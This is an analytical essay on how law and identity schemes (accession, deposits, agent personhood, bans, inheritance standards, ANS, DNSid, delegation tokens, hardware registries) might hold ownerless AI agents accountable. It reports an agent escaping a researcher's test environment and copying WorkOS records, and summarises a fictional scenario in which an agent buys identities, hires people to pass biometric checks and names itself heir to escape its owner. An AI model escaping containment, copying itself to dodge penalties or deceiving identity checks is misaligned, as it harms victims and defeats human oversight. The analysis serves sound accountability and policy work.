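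An agent created by another agent may never have had an obvious owner. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that if nobody asked for the new agent, nobody owns it. Fagan disagrees and tests the idea with an invented company, Parent, Inc., which tells an agent to make a profit from the company's patents. The agent sets up a separate business to sell medical software based on inventions it hasn't told Parent about. Fagan would still hold Parent responsible, since it built the agent and gave it the instruction. But this works only if someone can trace the new business to Parent. Agents that carry no record of their origin are ownerless in practice, even if someone is legally responsible for them.

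Other people will hide their connection to an agent on purpose. An owner can deny any link to it, have it collect payments in an anonymous cryptocurrency, and avoid both tax and lawsuits. Some people have motives besides money. Dean Ball, who writes the blog Hyperdimensional, reports meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release groups of ownerless agents, either as performance art or because they're convinced software can't be dangerous.

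Finally, an agent's owner may die. Property normally passes to the heirs, so the agent may still have a legal owner, but the heirs may not know it exists or may not have the key. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* adds that nothing on a blockchain distinguishes a dead owner from a sleeping one. An organisation can also disappear unnoticed, when its members stop voting and nobody formally closes it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about agents that were harmless when their owners died. If traders get used to letting one agent settle their disputes, the custom could outlive the agent's owner. Years later, the agent might still be applying rules that no longer suit the market, with nobody in a position to correct it.

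No one knows how common any of this will be. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that fully self-sustaining agents don't exist yet. Hiding an agent's owner is much easier than building one, since a blockchain register such as ERC-8004 lists an account without showing who controls it.

### Give every agent an owner

Fagan argues that the law should always assign an agent to somebody traceable, who then bears its liabilities and pays its taxes. Tax matters because an untaxed agent can undercut a taxed one.

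On a good day, the translation agent makes a profit of $6 from 18 accepted jobs, which leaves $4.50 if its owner pays 25% tax. An ownerless competitor with the same costs that paid no tax could charge about 8 cents less for each $3 job and still keep $4.50. The difference is small but grows with the profit margin, and customers who can't tell the two services apart have no reason to pay more.

Where someone can trace the agent, Fagan would apply accession, an old rule of property law under which the owner of a thing also owns what is closely connected to it. Just as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow, an agent's offspring would belong to the owner of the parent agent. Fagan also defends the rule on economic grounds, arguing that a company would invest less in useful agents if it might lose what they create.

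For agents that nobody can trace, the rule depends on where they run. If an agent is on a server that only one firm uses, the firm gets it. If it is on a large cloud service, Fagan sees no reason to give it to the cloud company, which did nothing to attract it and has no particular interest in improving it. Instead, the agent would go to the first person to take control of it, as a wild animal goes to the hunter who catches it. Fagan suggests decrypted access as the test of control, because a person either has it or doesn't. The new owner could keep the agent or sell it to someone who could make better use of it.

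Capturing an agent might cost more than it is worth, especially if the agent hacks computers or sells stolen contracts. Governments or charities could then offer a bounty. Fagan wouldn't make the government the default owner, because ownership would give it no actual control and less reason to capture the agent quickly.

The proposal would help most with agents that are lost but easy to take over, such as a forgotten program with a readable key file. It would help much less with agents designed to have no owner. If protected hardware seals an agent's key, even the person who launched the agent can't read the key, and a bounty hunter who copied the program would not get its wallet or identity.

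A right to capture also requires a reliable way to show that an agent has no owner. Fagan notes that US law currently forbids breaking into cloud accounts and would have to change. Under the new rule, a thief could take a valuable agent from a privacy-conscious owner and claim that it had looked abandoned. A captor who accepts future taxes and liabilities may also refuse to pay for what the agent did before, so the law firm still would not recover its losses.

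### Make the agent post a deposit

If nobody can be found to pay claims against an agent, perhaps the agent could set money aside in advance. Leibo and colleagues take their model from ancient Rome, where a slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. People who dealt with the slave could claim against the fund, and the owner's liability was limited to it. Similarly, an AI agent might have to register some capital or buy insurance before it could trade.

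A deposit makes it more expensive for an agent to escape its past. The agent can generate a new key for nothing, but a new identity would need a new deposit. Whether the deposit discourages cheating depends on its size. Let S be the deposit, G the gain from cheating, and p the probability that the agent gets caught and loses the deposit. If it keeps the gain either way, cheating loses money on average only when:

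pS > G

With a deposit of $5,000 and an even chance of getting caught, any fraud worth more than $2,500 still pays. That deposit would probably be enough to protect people who buy $3 translations, but not the law firm, because the terms of a large merger could be worth millions to the right buyer. Raising the deposit to match would shut out almost every honest translation agent. The formula also works only if the agent takes the possible loss into account, which a badly designed or hijacked agent may not do.

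Insurance could cover larger losses without tying up so much money. But an insurer has to estimate the risk, and the model behind the key could change the day after the insurer issues the policy. The insurer might well require a human sponsor, which would give the agent an owner again.

Xu suggests that agents with no assets could pledge their reputation, so that an agent that defaulted on a loan would lose its good record. This gives an agent that plans to stay in business a reason to repay. But the lender gets nothing if the agent defaults, and the law firm would get nothing either.

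### Let people sue the agent

Leibo and colleagues would go further and let courts treat some agents as legal persons for limited purposes. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. For example, an agent might be able to sign contracts and answer lawsuits without having a vote or being considered conscious.

Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts allow a claim against the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the victim from the proceeds. Under their proposal, a court could seize an agent's money in the same way, or "arrest" its software.

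They consider the simpler rule that every agent must have a responsible owner, and give two reasons why it wouldn't be enough. First, an owner could argue that they hadn't controlled or foreseen what the agent did. Lawmakers could deal with that by making owners liable regardless of fault, which Fagan also suggests. Second, the owner may be dead or may never have been identified, which is harder to address with a rule about owners.

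But an agent is much harder to seize than a ship. A ship is one large object that eventually has to enter a port, while the translation agent's program can run in several places at once. A court can't force a sealed wallet open, though it may be able to get an issuer to freeze any stablecoins inside. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and obtain new credentials, as the directors of a failed company sometimes start a new one to escape its debts.

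They describe two ways to make that harder. In one, each agent has a permanent, non-transferable registration that a court can revoke. In the other, an agent can trade only if other agents or organisations supervise it and share the consequences when it does harm. For instance, a marketplace that had vouched for the translation agent might face closer monitoring. The second approach gives supervisors a reason to refuse a suspicious newcomer, but it also disadvantages an honest newcomer that nobody knows.

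The usual objection to personhood is that it would shield the people behind the agent. Suppose someone launches an agent with $100 in its wallet, has it sell stolen contracts, and collects the proceeds through a string of other accounts. When the law firm sues, the launcher says the agent is liable, and the agent has only $100. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They would let courts freeze or seize an agent's funds but keep people liable if they had played a substantial part in its deployment or had benefited from it, particularly where required safeguards were missing. The law firm could then seek compensation from the agent as well as the launcher. The objection applies to laws that let the agent's liability replace everyone else's.

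Personhood wouldn't make agents easier to trace either. Fagan points out that an agent with legal rights could create untraceable agents of its own, have them do the risky work and secretly collect their earnings. It would then be hiding behind them as a human owner might.

The state laws against AI personhood in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah seem to rule out most of this proposal there. They may still allow the part that would help victims most, which is taking money from a wallet to pay a claim, because a court doesn't necessarily have to treat the wallet's holder as a legal person to do that.

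### Ban ownerless agents, or register them?

A government could instead ban ownerless agents. It might make releasing one a crime and forbid companies from hosting, paying or trading with any agent that couldn't name its owner.

Ball, in Hyperdimensional, argues that a complete ban would probably make things worse. Running a model costs money, so an agent with no sponsor has to earn money to keep running. If the law bars such agents from earning it legally, the ones that survive will be those that steal, hack or blackmail people with secrets found in public data. Ball compares this to the war on drugs, which worsened some of the drug trade's harms.

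Ball would treat agents that have a human user differently from those that don't. If an agent has a user, anyone it deals with should be able to see the link, so that they can hold the user accountable for carelessness or malice. In many situations, showing this link would be compulsory. People would need unique identifiers too. To protect anonymous speech, the system could confirm that a person had opened a social media account without revealing who, but Ball would probably not let anyone order synthetic DNA anonymously.

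Agents without an owner would each keep one permanent identifier and could trade freely unless they were blacklisted for crimes and had their assets frozen. Ball sees a further benefit in blacklisting every ownerless agent that runs on an offender's model. AI agents may soon do most of the research at AI companies, and the threat of a shared blacklisting would give them a reason to make their successors behave well.

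Even law-abiding ownerless agents would face limits in the physical world. By default, only agents tied to a responsible human could buy property or operate heavy machinery, because Ball doesn't want ownerless agents to buy up the houses on a street and bulldoze them.

None of this infrastructure exists. Ball expects the US government would fail if it led the work, because it lacks the competence and Americans distrust federal identity schemes. Ball suggests that a start-up or non-profit might do better.

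The comparison with drugs supports Ball's argument only in part. An agent that can't earn money legally could stop running instead of turning to crime. How many would turn to crime depends on how profitable it is and how easily an agent can find a host that ignores the ban. Legal work may not draw many agents away from crime anyway. Ball expects ownerless agents to compete for online jobs until the pay barely covers their running costs. If so, an agent loses very little by being blacklisted, and crime that pays better will attract agents whether or not honest work is legal.

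An argument that Leibo and colleagues take from the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein gives Ball's view some support. Penalties can't deter an agent with no property rights, because it has nothing to lose, but they could deter one that has built up savings and a good name. The argument is more convincing for the translation agent after five successful years than for an agent launched last week.

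Ball also says that ownerless agents are inevitable and that no regulation could have prevented them. One reader of the post called this "outrageous" and complained that the people building the technology describe it as inevitable and wait for somebody else to stop them. Qu and colleagues argue more cautiously that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rarer but can't eliminate them, because agents can spread across countries and some people will ignore the law. They add that even a few could do a lot of damage, as early computer viruses did.

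Even if ownerless agents are inevitable, a ban could be worthwhile. Fraud is inevitable too, and laws against it are still worth having if they make it less common. If even a few ownerless agents could be very harmful, keeping the number down is worth some effort.

A government could also punish people for releasing ownerless agents while registering the agents that already exist. Ball's argument allows for this, since Ball thinks people may one day regard deliberate release as a crime. The two policies would partly conflict, because anyone thinking of releasing an agent would know that it could later take part in a legal market. But a ban on release applies to people, who can be fined and imprisoned, and it gives agents no extra reason to turn to crime.

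Another reader was concerned that an identity system can show who is accountable for a decision without showing whether it was right. A properly registered agent could still give a customer a dangerously wrong translation of a medical letter.

### What if the law requires an heir?

Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* explores what might happen if every agent on a blockchain had to have a human owner. The paper presents an imaginary Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated February 2035. Each owner must name an heir, who has a limited time to claim the agent after the owner dies. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few of them vote, the agent passes to a collectively controlled fund of unclaimed agents. The idea has a real precedent in ERC-7878, a proposal that lets people leave blockchain tokens to an heir.

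The authors developed the scenario as a game with the help of language models, in which one side designed rules and the other attacked them. It had six stages:

1. An owner launches an agent and collects its profits.
2. The owner dies and the agent carries on.
3. The designers introduce the inheritance standard.
4. Attackers go after the proof of death. They bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent, or hide a real death and keep the profits. An heir also gains a motive for murder.
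5. The designers require several independent witnesses, who put down deposits, and give the supposedly dead owner time to object. Each fix brings back another of the institutions that blockchains were meant to replace.
6. An agent obeys every rule and still escapes. It buys identity credentials on the black market, pays people to take biometric tests for it, and names one of its own wallets as the heir. When its real owner dies, it inherits itself.

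By the end, the register lists a verified human owner, but nobody can arrange to meet that person. If the designers added a stricter test of whether the owner is human, the agent could hire someone to pass that too. Stricter tests also make a verified human identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to sell theirs.

The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of this is. It also relies on a remarkably capable agent that wants to be free of its owner. A human fraudster could use the last trick much sooner, by paying a stranger to pose as the owner of an agent that the fraudster secretly controls. Criminals already put companies in other people's names this way.

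The standard would still be useful when people were honest. An owner who named a daughter as heir would leave her a working agent and the means to switch it off, and the agent's customers would have someone to complain to. The daughter might not want it, though, and the paper leaves open what happens to an agent that every heir refuses. Anyone could also launch an ownerless agent on an open blockchain without following ERC-42424, so the standard would matter only if hosts, marketplaces and payment companies turned away agents that didn't follow it.

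## Can a lasting identity lead back to a responsible person?

An intruder broke into WorkOS, a maker of login software, on 30 October 2026 and copied many records from one of its sales tools. A week later, the company identified the intruder as an AI agent for security work that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, WorkOS didn't trace the owner itself; the researcher came forward after seeing the company's first notice, which allowed investigators to match the evidence to their logs.

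The agent had an owner, but it carried nothing that linked it to that owner. Several groups want agents to keep lasting identities that other people can trace. Most attach the identity to a domain name. Others rely on a permission signed by the owner, and one proposal uses a computer's security chip.

### Registering under the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) began at the domain registrar GoDaddy. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, an Internet-Draft by Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, described the procedure in April 2026. On 10 November 2026, ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, backed by eleven organisations including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce.

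Suppose the translation agent's owner has the domain goodtranslations.com and wants to register the agent at agent.goodtranslations.com:

1. The owner's software generates the agent's keys. It sends the public ones, the agent's address and a version number to a registration authority, the organisation that handles applications.
2. The authority asks the owner to prove control of the domain by placing a particular value in its DNS records or on its website. Websites already get their security certificates this way.
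3. The authority obtains two certificates. One covers the agent's web address, and the other covers its full ANS name, `ans://v1.0.0.agent.goodtranslations.com`.
4. The owner adds DNS records that the authority has prepared.
5. The authority enters the registration in a public log. The log's structure lets outsiders detect any attempt to change or remove an old entry.

Before the law firm's agent sends a contract, it can check the registration without an account with the authority. It confirms that the log contains this certificate for this agent, that nobody has revoked the registration, and that the program at the other end can use the matching secret key. It can also do this offline, using a signed receipt from the log and a short-lived statement of the agent's status.

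The April draft requires a new version number and a new registration whenever the owner changes the agent's code. The log therefore records which version the owner declared and when, but it can't prove that the declaration was true. An owner who secretly swaps the model and keeps the old version number will still pass these checks.

The specification is unfinished. The project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, calls the documents "drafts under active development", although the Linux Foundation described the specification in November as "now formalized". Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that there are seven documents, all at version 0.1.0 or 0.2.0, and that the certificate for the versioned name is now optional. CircleID reports that a Cloud Security Alliance review in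 June found only mock cryptography in the project's sample software.

### Which company is behind the domain?

Courtney and colleagues explain the need for ANS with the example of a company's payment agent instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier. The supplier's invoicing agent has a valid website certificate, but a fraudster could get one too by registering a similar-looking domain, because the usual kind of certificate proves only that its holder controls the domain.

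A basic ANS registration has the same weakness. The fraudster controls the look-alike domain and so can complete all five steps and appear in the public log. The April draft describes three levels of checking (Bronze, Silver and Gold), but the higher levels only add evidence that the certificate and the log entry are authentic. Even at Gold, the payment agent needs to know the supplier's real domain beforehand.

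The draft's remedy is an optional link to an organisation, for example through a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for companies and other legal bodies. Le Fil IA lists this part as postponed. The link would help the payment agent, because the fraudster would have to obtain the real supplier's code or use a different one. It would help the law firm less, because a shell company can have a genuine code but no money and a director who has never heard of the translation agent.

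Unlike ERC-8004, which lets the buyer of a token keep the agent's reviews, ANS requires the authority to revoke the old registration once it detects that the domain has been sold. The authority checks control of the domain again at each renewal and new version, and a monitoring service watches the domain's public ownership record. That record may show little, since most registrars hide their customers' details. The sale of the company that owns the domain could also go unnoticed, because the registrant stays the same.

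### DNSid, Groundmark and Verisign's records

Identity Digital, which says it runs more than 34 million domains, takes a narrower approach with DNSid, in which the agent's owner publishes a single signed text record in the DNS. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, a German newsletter article, says the aim is a lasting identity that others can still trace to a responsible party after the agent's key or the domain's owner has changed. This would matter to the law firm if it discovered the theft a year later, when goodtranslations.com already belonged to someone else. In September, Identity Digital moved the work into a new company called Known.

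Groundmark, a project led by Elliot Noss, former head of the domain company Tucows, has no central register. The agent signs each request, and the receiver finds the public key in a text record under the operator's domain. DNSSEC, a system of signatures for DNS records, lets the receiver detect a forged record. A separate identity service then confirms who the operator is.

That service must disclose how it checks operators, which Noss considers the main difference from rival proposals. The disclosure is useful because "confirmed" could mean that somebody inspected a passport and called the company, or that somebody clicked a link in an email. A customer could accept the email check for a $3 translation and refuse it for a merger contract. But the customer still has to trust the service to carry out the checks it describes.

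Verisign, which runs .com, mainly wants to make agents easier to find. Its engineers propose two new types of DNS record. AIDISCA would give an agent's address, protocol and abilities, along with data for checking its keys. AIINDEX would list the domain names where such records exist. A customer's software could use these records to discover that goodtranslations.com offers a translation agent, but they would not show who would pay if the translation were wrong.

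None of these proposals is an internet standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) held a special session called DAWN at its July meeting in Vienna to find out whether enough people would work on the subject and whether they could agree on a task. As of early September, according to Domain Brief, participants were still discussing a draft charter and no working group existed. The IETF had scheduled its next meeting for 14 to 20 November in San Francisco.

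### Alice signs a permission

Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, joined the advisory board for DNSid's developers in July. Domain Brief reports that Cerf wants to know what authority an agent has, where that authority comes from, who is liable for its conduct and why anyone should trust it. A domain name might help someone find the liable party, but it doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. ANS's current documents don't cover delegation.

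The ABCD framework, proposed by Ramil and colleagues, includes delegation, which is the D in its name. In their example, Alice owns a trading agent and signs a credential that lets it trade up to $50,000 within a set period. The credential names Alice's decentralized identifier (DID) as the issuer and the agent's DID as the subject, so another agent can't use it.

Suppose the agent offers to buy something for $30,000. The seller's software checks the agent's key and Alice's signature, as it would for any credential, and confirms that $30,000 is within the limit. Finally, it applies a test that Ramil and colleagues define as:

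Authorised at time t = Owned and Delegated and (t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂) and not Revoked

"Owned" means that a record names Alice as the agent's owner, and "Delegated" means that she has granted this permission. If any part is false, the seller should refuse. Alice's money is in a blockchain wallet whose program runs the same test, so a seller who skipped it still wouldn't get paid for an unauthorised trade.

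The permission must still be valid when the blockchain finalises the transaction. If the permission ends at noon, the wallet rejects a trade that the agent submits at 11:59 and the blockchain finalises at 12:01. The same rule applies if Alice notices something wrong and cancels the permission early. If her cancellation and the agent's last trade are both waiting and the blockchain finalises the trade first, the trade goes through. Ramil and colleagues propose a challenge window to reduce this risk.

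The example is less clear about whether the $50,000 limits each trade or the total. Elsewhere, the paper labels a limit of the same size "maxTradeSize", which suggests a cap on each trade. If so, ten trades could cost Alice $500,000. A seller can check a per-trade cap from the credential alone, but needs a record of what the agent has already spent to check a cap on the total.

After t₂, the agent keeps its DID, its history and its ability to sign, but it can't trade on Alice's behalf until she signs a new credential. An agent can therefore have a permanent identity without permanent authority, which answers one of the main worries about lasting keys.

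But the ownership record doesn't expire when the permission does. If the agent used its own key to sell stolen contracts the following week, the record would still lead to Alice, and a court would have to decide whether she was liable for something she never authorised. The record also leads only to Alice's DID, and anyone can create a DID. Unless somebody has checked her identity and signed a statement about it, "Alice" could be a made-up person or another agent.

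### Passing authority along a chain

Agents often delegate tasks to other agents, each of which may need some of the original authority. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) records these delegations in a token that grows with every hand-off.

Suppose the law firm's office manager lets the firm's agent spend up to $100 on language services. The manager signs the first block of the token, which states the permission, the budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of hand-offs. The firm's agent hires the translation agent and adds a signed block that lets it spend $20 on proofreading. The translation agent then hires a terminology checker and adds another block with a limit of $5.

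Every block must record who is delegating to whom and for what purpose, and it can only narrow the authority in the block before it. If the translation agent tried to pass on $50, the next agent's software would reject the token without contacting the office manager. After finishing the work, an agent may choose to add a block recording the result and the cost.

Each hand-off adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. When Prakash ran the protocol with agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The software also rejected all 600 attacks in a test covering six types. The added data and time are therefore poor reasons to leave delegation out. Prakash cites a security scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP, none of which checked who was calling.

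Narrowing each block limits what one branch of the chain can do, but not what several branches can do together. If the firm's agent hired five translators and gave each a $100 limit, every token would look valid on its own. Somebody would have to track the translators' combined spending to keep it within the manager's budget.

The chain leads back to the signer of the first block, which Prakash says may be a "human or system". AIP also accepts bare keys as identities. A customer could therefore follow a valid chain of signatures back to a program that has no acknowledged owner.

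### One identity per device

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying identities to hardware. Many computers contain a security chip with a unique key, installed by the manufacturer, that software can't copy out. To register, an agent proves that it has access to such a chip. The register then gives it a permanent identifier, such as `urn:aid:global:a7f3c2e9`, and accepts only one identity per chip.

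Drake says that anyone who wants N false identities would therefore have to buy N devices. This would make many existing frauds more expensive. On the Base blockchain, one operator used 80 wallets to post perfect scores for agents, paying no more than a few dollars in fees. With 80 USB security keys at, say, $30 each, the same campaign would have cost $2,400.

But the claim holds only for some of the identities in Drake's own register, which also admits agents without a physical chip:

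| Trust tier | Where the key is | What limits the number of identities |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A computer's security chip | One per chip |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | One per card or key |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | The hardware, though the quality of proof varies by maker |
| Virtual | A simulated chip on a shared machine | Nothing, for whoever runs the machine |
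| Declared | Ordinary software | Nothing |

A service that wants protection from false identities has to turn away agents in the lower tiers, including many honest ones that run on rented cloud servers. Drake suggests that a financial service might do this, while a public chat service could accept all agents but set different limits on their use.

Even in the top tier, the limit of one identity per chip applies only within a single namespace, which is one section of the register. Organisations can run their own namespaces, and if they don't share records, one chip could support an identity in each. Anyone who compared the chips' fingerprints across namespaces would notice. A criminal who controls thousands of hacked computers might also be able to use their chips without buying any.

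The permanence could also cause trouble for honest people. Drake's register can disable the link between a chip and an identity but never remove it, so someone who buys a used laptop might find its chip already linked to an agent with a terrible reputation.

Drake's proposal also does the least to identify a person. It describes human operators as "accommodated but not required" and compares the register to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". An investigator who traced the translation agent would reach a particular chip and its manufacturer, but would need ordinary detective work to find out who bought the computer. The draft was due to expire on 16 October 2026.

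### When someone steals the key

Ramil and colleagues prove that an attacker has almost no chance of impersonating a registered agent without its secret key. But under all of these designs, anyone who steals the key can produce signatures as valid as the agent's own.

Delegation at least limits the damage from a stolen key. Someone who steals the trading agent's key can use only the permissions Alice has granted, and only until t₂. Stealing Alice's key would be far worse, because the thief could sign new permissions for any number of agents, and the records would show Alice as responsible for all of them. Alice therefore has good reason to keep her key on a separate device that she uses only to sign permissions.

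Under ANS, the owner can revoke the registration after a theft, but the revocation takes time to reach other agents. Le Fil IA puts the worst-case delay at 2 hours and 10 minutes for agents that check offline. During that time, the law firm's agent could carry out every check correctly and still send a confidential contract to the thief.

A thief could also take over the owner's account at the domain registrar, prove control of the domain, and obtain new certificates without stealing the agent's key. The fraudulent registration would appear in the public log, so an owner who was watching it could object. The ANS monitoring service would publish any mismatch it found, but it cannot revoke anything.

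Storing a key in a security chip makes it much harder to copy, but someone who takes control of the computer may not need a copy. They can use the chip to sign whatever they like for as long as they have access.

### A known owner doesn't make an agent safe

The researcher whose agent entered WorkOS's sales tool came forward voluntarily, but only after the agent had taken the records. A traceable identity might have shortened the investigation by a week, but it would not have made the test environment more secure.

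The ANS project's website says, "Applications still decide what a peer may do." Courtney and colleagues describe three layers of trust and assign only identity to ANS. Outside auditors would report on whether the operator follows good security practices, and scoring services would track the agent's conduct. Conduct is the hardest to measure, judging by the false reviews in ERC-8004's registers. A scoring service that accepted anonymous reviews under ANS would have the same problem.

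Making owners identifiable still changes their incentives. A business with a reputation and a bank account will probably test its agents more carefully if customers can trace the agents back to it. The effect is weakest for owners with nothing to lose, such as the director of the shell company.

### What tracing does to privacy

Entries in the ANS log are public and can never be removed. If a translator who works with political refugees registers an agent under a domain that contains the translator's own name, anyone can look up when the agent started, how often it changed and when it stopped. The log doesn't list customers, but the translator's name might be enough for a hostile government to act on.

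Ramil and colleagues let an agent disclose different facts to different people. For example, it might show an auditor only its own DID and its owner's DID, and withhold its trading record. But every disclosure includes the agent's DID, so two customers who compared what they were shown would know that they had dealt with the same agent and the same owner.

An identity service like the one in Groundmark could protect operators better if it told customers only that it had verified the operator, and gave the operator's name to a court when ordered to. Domain registrars already do something similar with registrants' details. The service would then hold a list of who runs which agents, and both thieves and governments would want it. The translator may still be safer with such a service than with a public log, because the service can refuse an improper request, while nobody can withdraw an entry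 from the log.

### Who profits from the names?

CircleID's full headline includes the words "the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It". GoDaddy sells domain names, Verisign and Identity Digital run registries that collect fees for them, and Groundmark's founder used to run a registrar. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026), by GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, presents the internet's existing system as the blueprint for agents and discloses that GoDaddy contributed to ANS. If every agent needed a domain, all these companies would have a large new market.

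Scott Courtney, a GoDaddy vice president and the lead author of the April draft, offers what amounts to a reply in the Linux Foundation's announcement of DNS-AID, a related project for finding agents. Courtney says the DNS works "because no single operator owns it". Under the ANS draft, any organisation can likewise run a registration authority or a public log, and several are expected to compete.

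Competition between sellers would keep prices down, but agents would still need domains. A better defence is that an owner doesn't have to buy a domain for each agent. The owner of goodtranslations.com can create agent1.goodtranslations.com and a thousand more like it without paying for another name. A company that already has a website may not need to buy anything more from the domain industry, except perhaps the registration service.

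GoDaddy would have some advantage in selling that service. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, written before the Linux Foundation took over the project, says that for domains bought from GoDaddy, the company automatically proves control and adds the DNS records. Customers who bought their domains elsewhere have to add the records themselves. The convenience is modest, and any registrar could offer it to its own customers.

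The commercial interest is a reason to check the designs' claims closely, especially when a company describes proof of domain control as proof of identity, but it doesn't make the designs wrong. The hardware register has a similar conflict of interest, since Drake works for 1id.com, which issues such identities, and the draft would let registrars sell agents readable names.

### Does an agent have to take part?

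A lasting identity can lead back to a responsible person only if that person is willing to be identified. ANS, DNSid, Groundmark and signed delegations let honest owners prove that they are behind an agent, but owners who prefer to hide can run one without registering it or signing a delegation. Anyone can still generate a bare key.

Courtney and colleagues believe that regulators are moving towards compulsory identity for agents, citing Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and a request for comments from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither supports this very well. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which a chatbot can do without naming its owner, and a request for comments imposes no duty on anyone.

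Businesses could create the pressure to register themselves. If banks, marketplaces and hosting companies refused agents that had no traceable owner, an honest agent would need to register to work. Losing an identity would also penalize its owner, who would lose access to all those services. Small operators might find the requirements expensive, so a business that sells $3 translations could reasonably ask for less proof than a bank.

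A service can refuse an agent only if it recognises that it is dealing with one, and stricter rules would give more agents a reason to sign in with their owners' passwords rather than identify themselves as agents. To prevent this, services would have to stop accepting shared passwords and give owners a better way to authorise their agents, such as a delegation credential.

The WorkOS intruder would have been a difficult case even with all of this in place. The researcher could have given the agent an identity, and under Groundmark's design its signed requests would have led WorkOS to the researcher's domain. But the agent had escaped the environment meant to control it, and it could have sent its requests unsigned.
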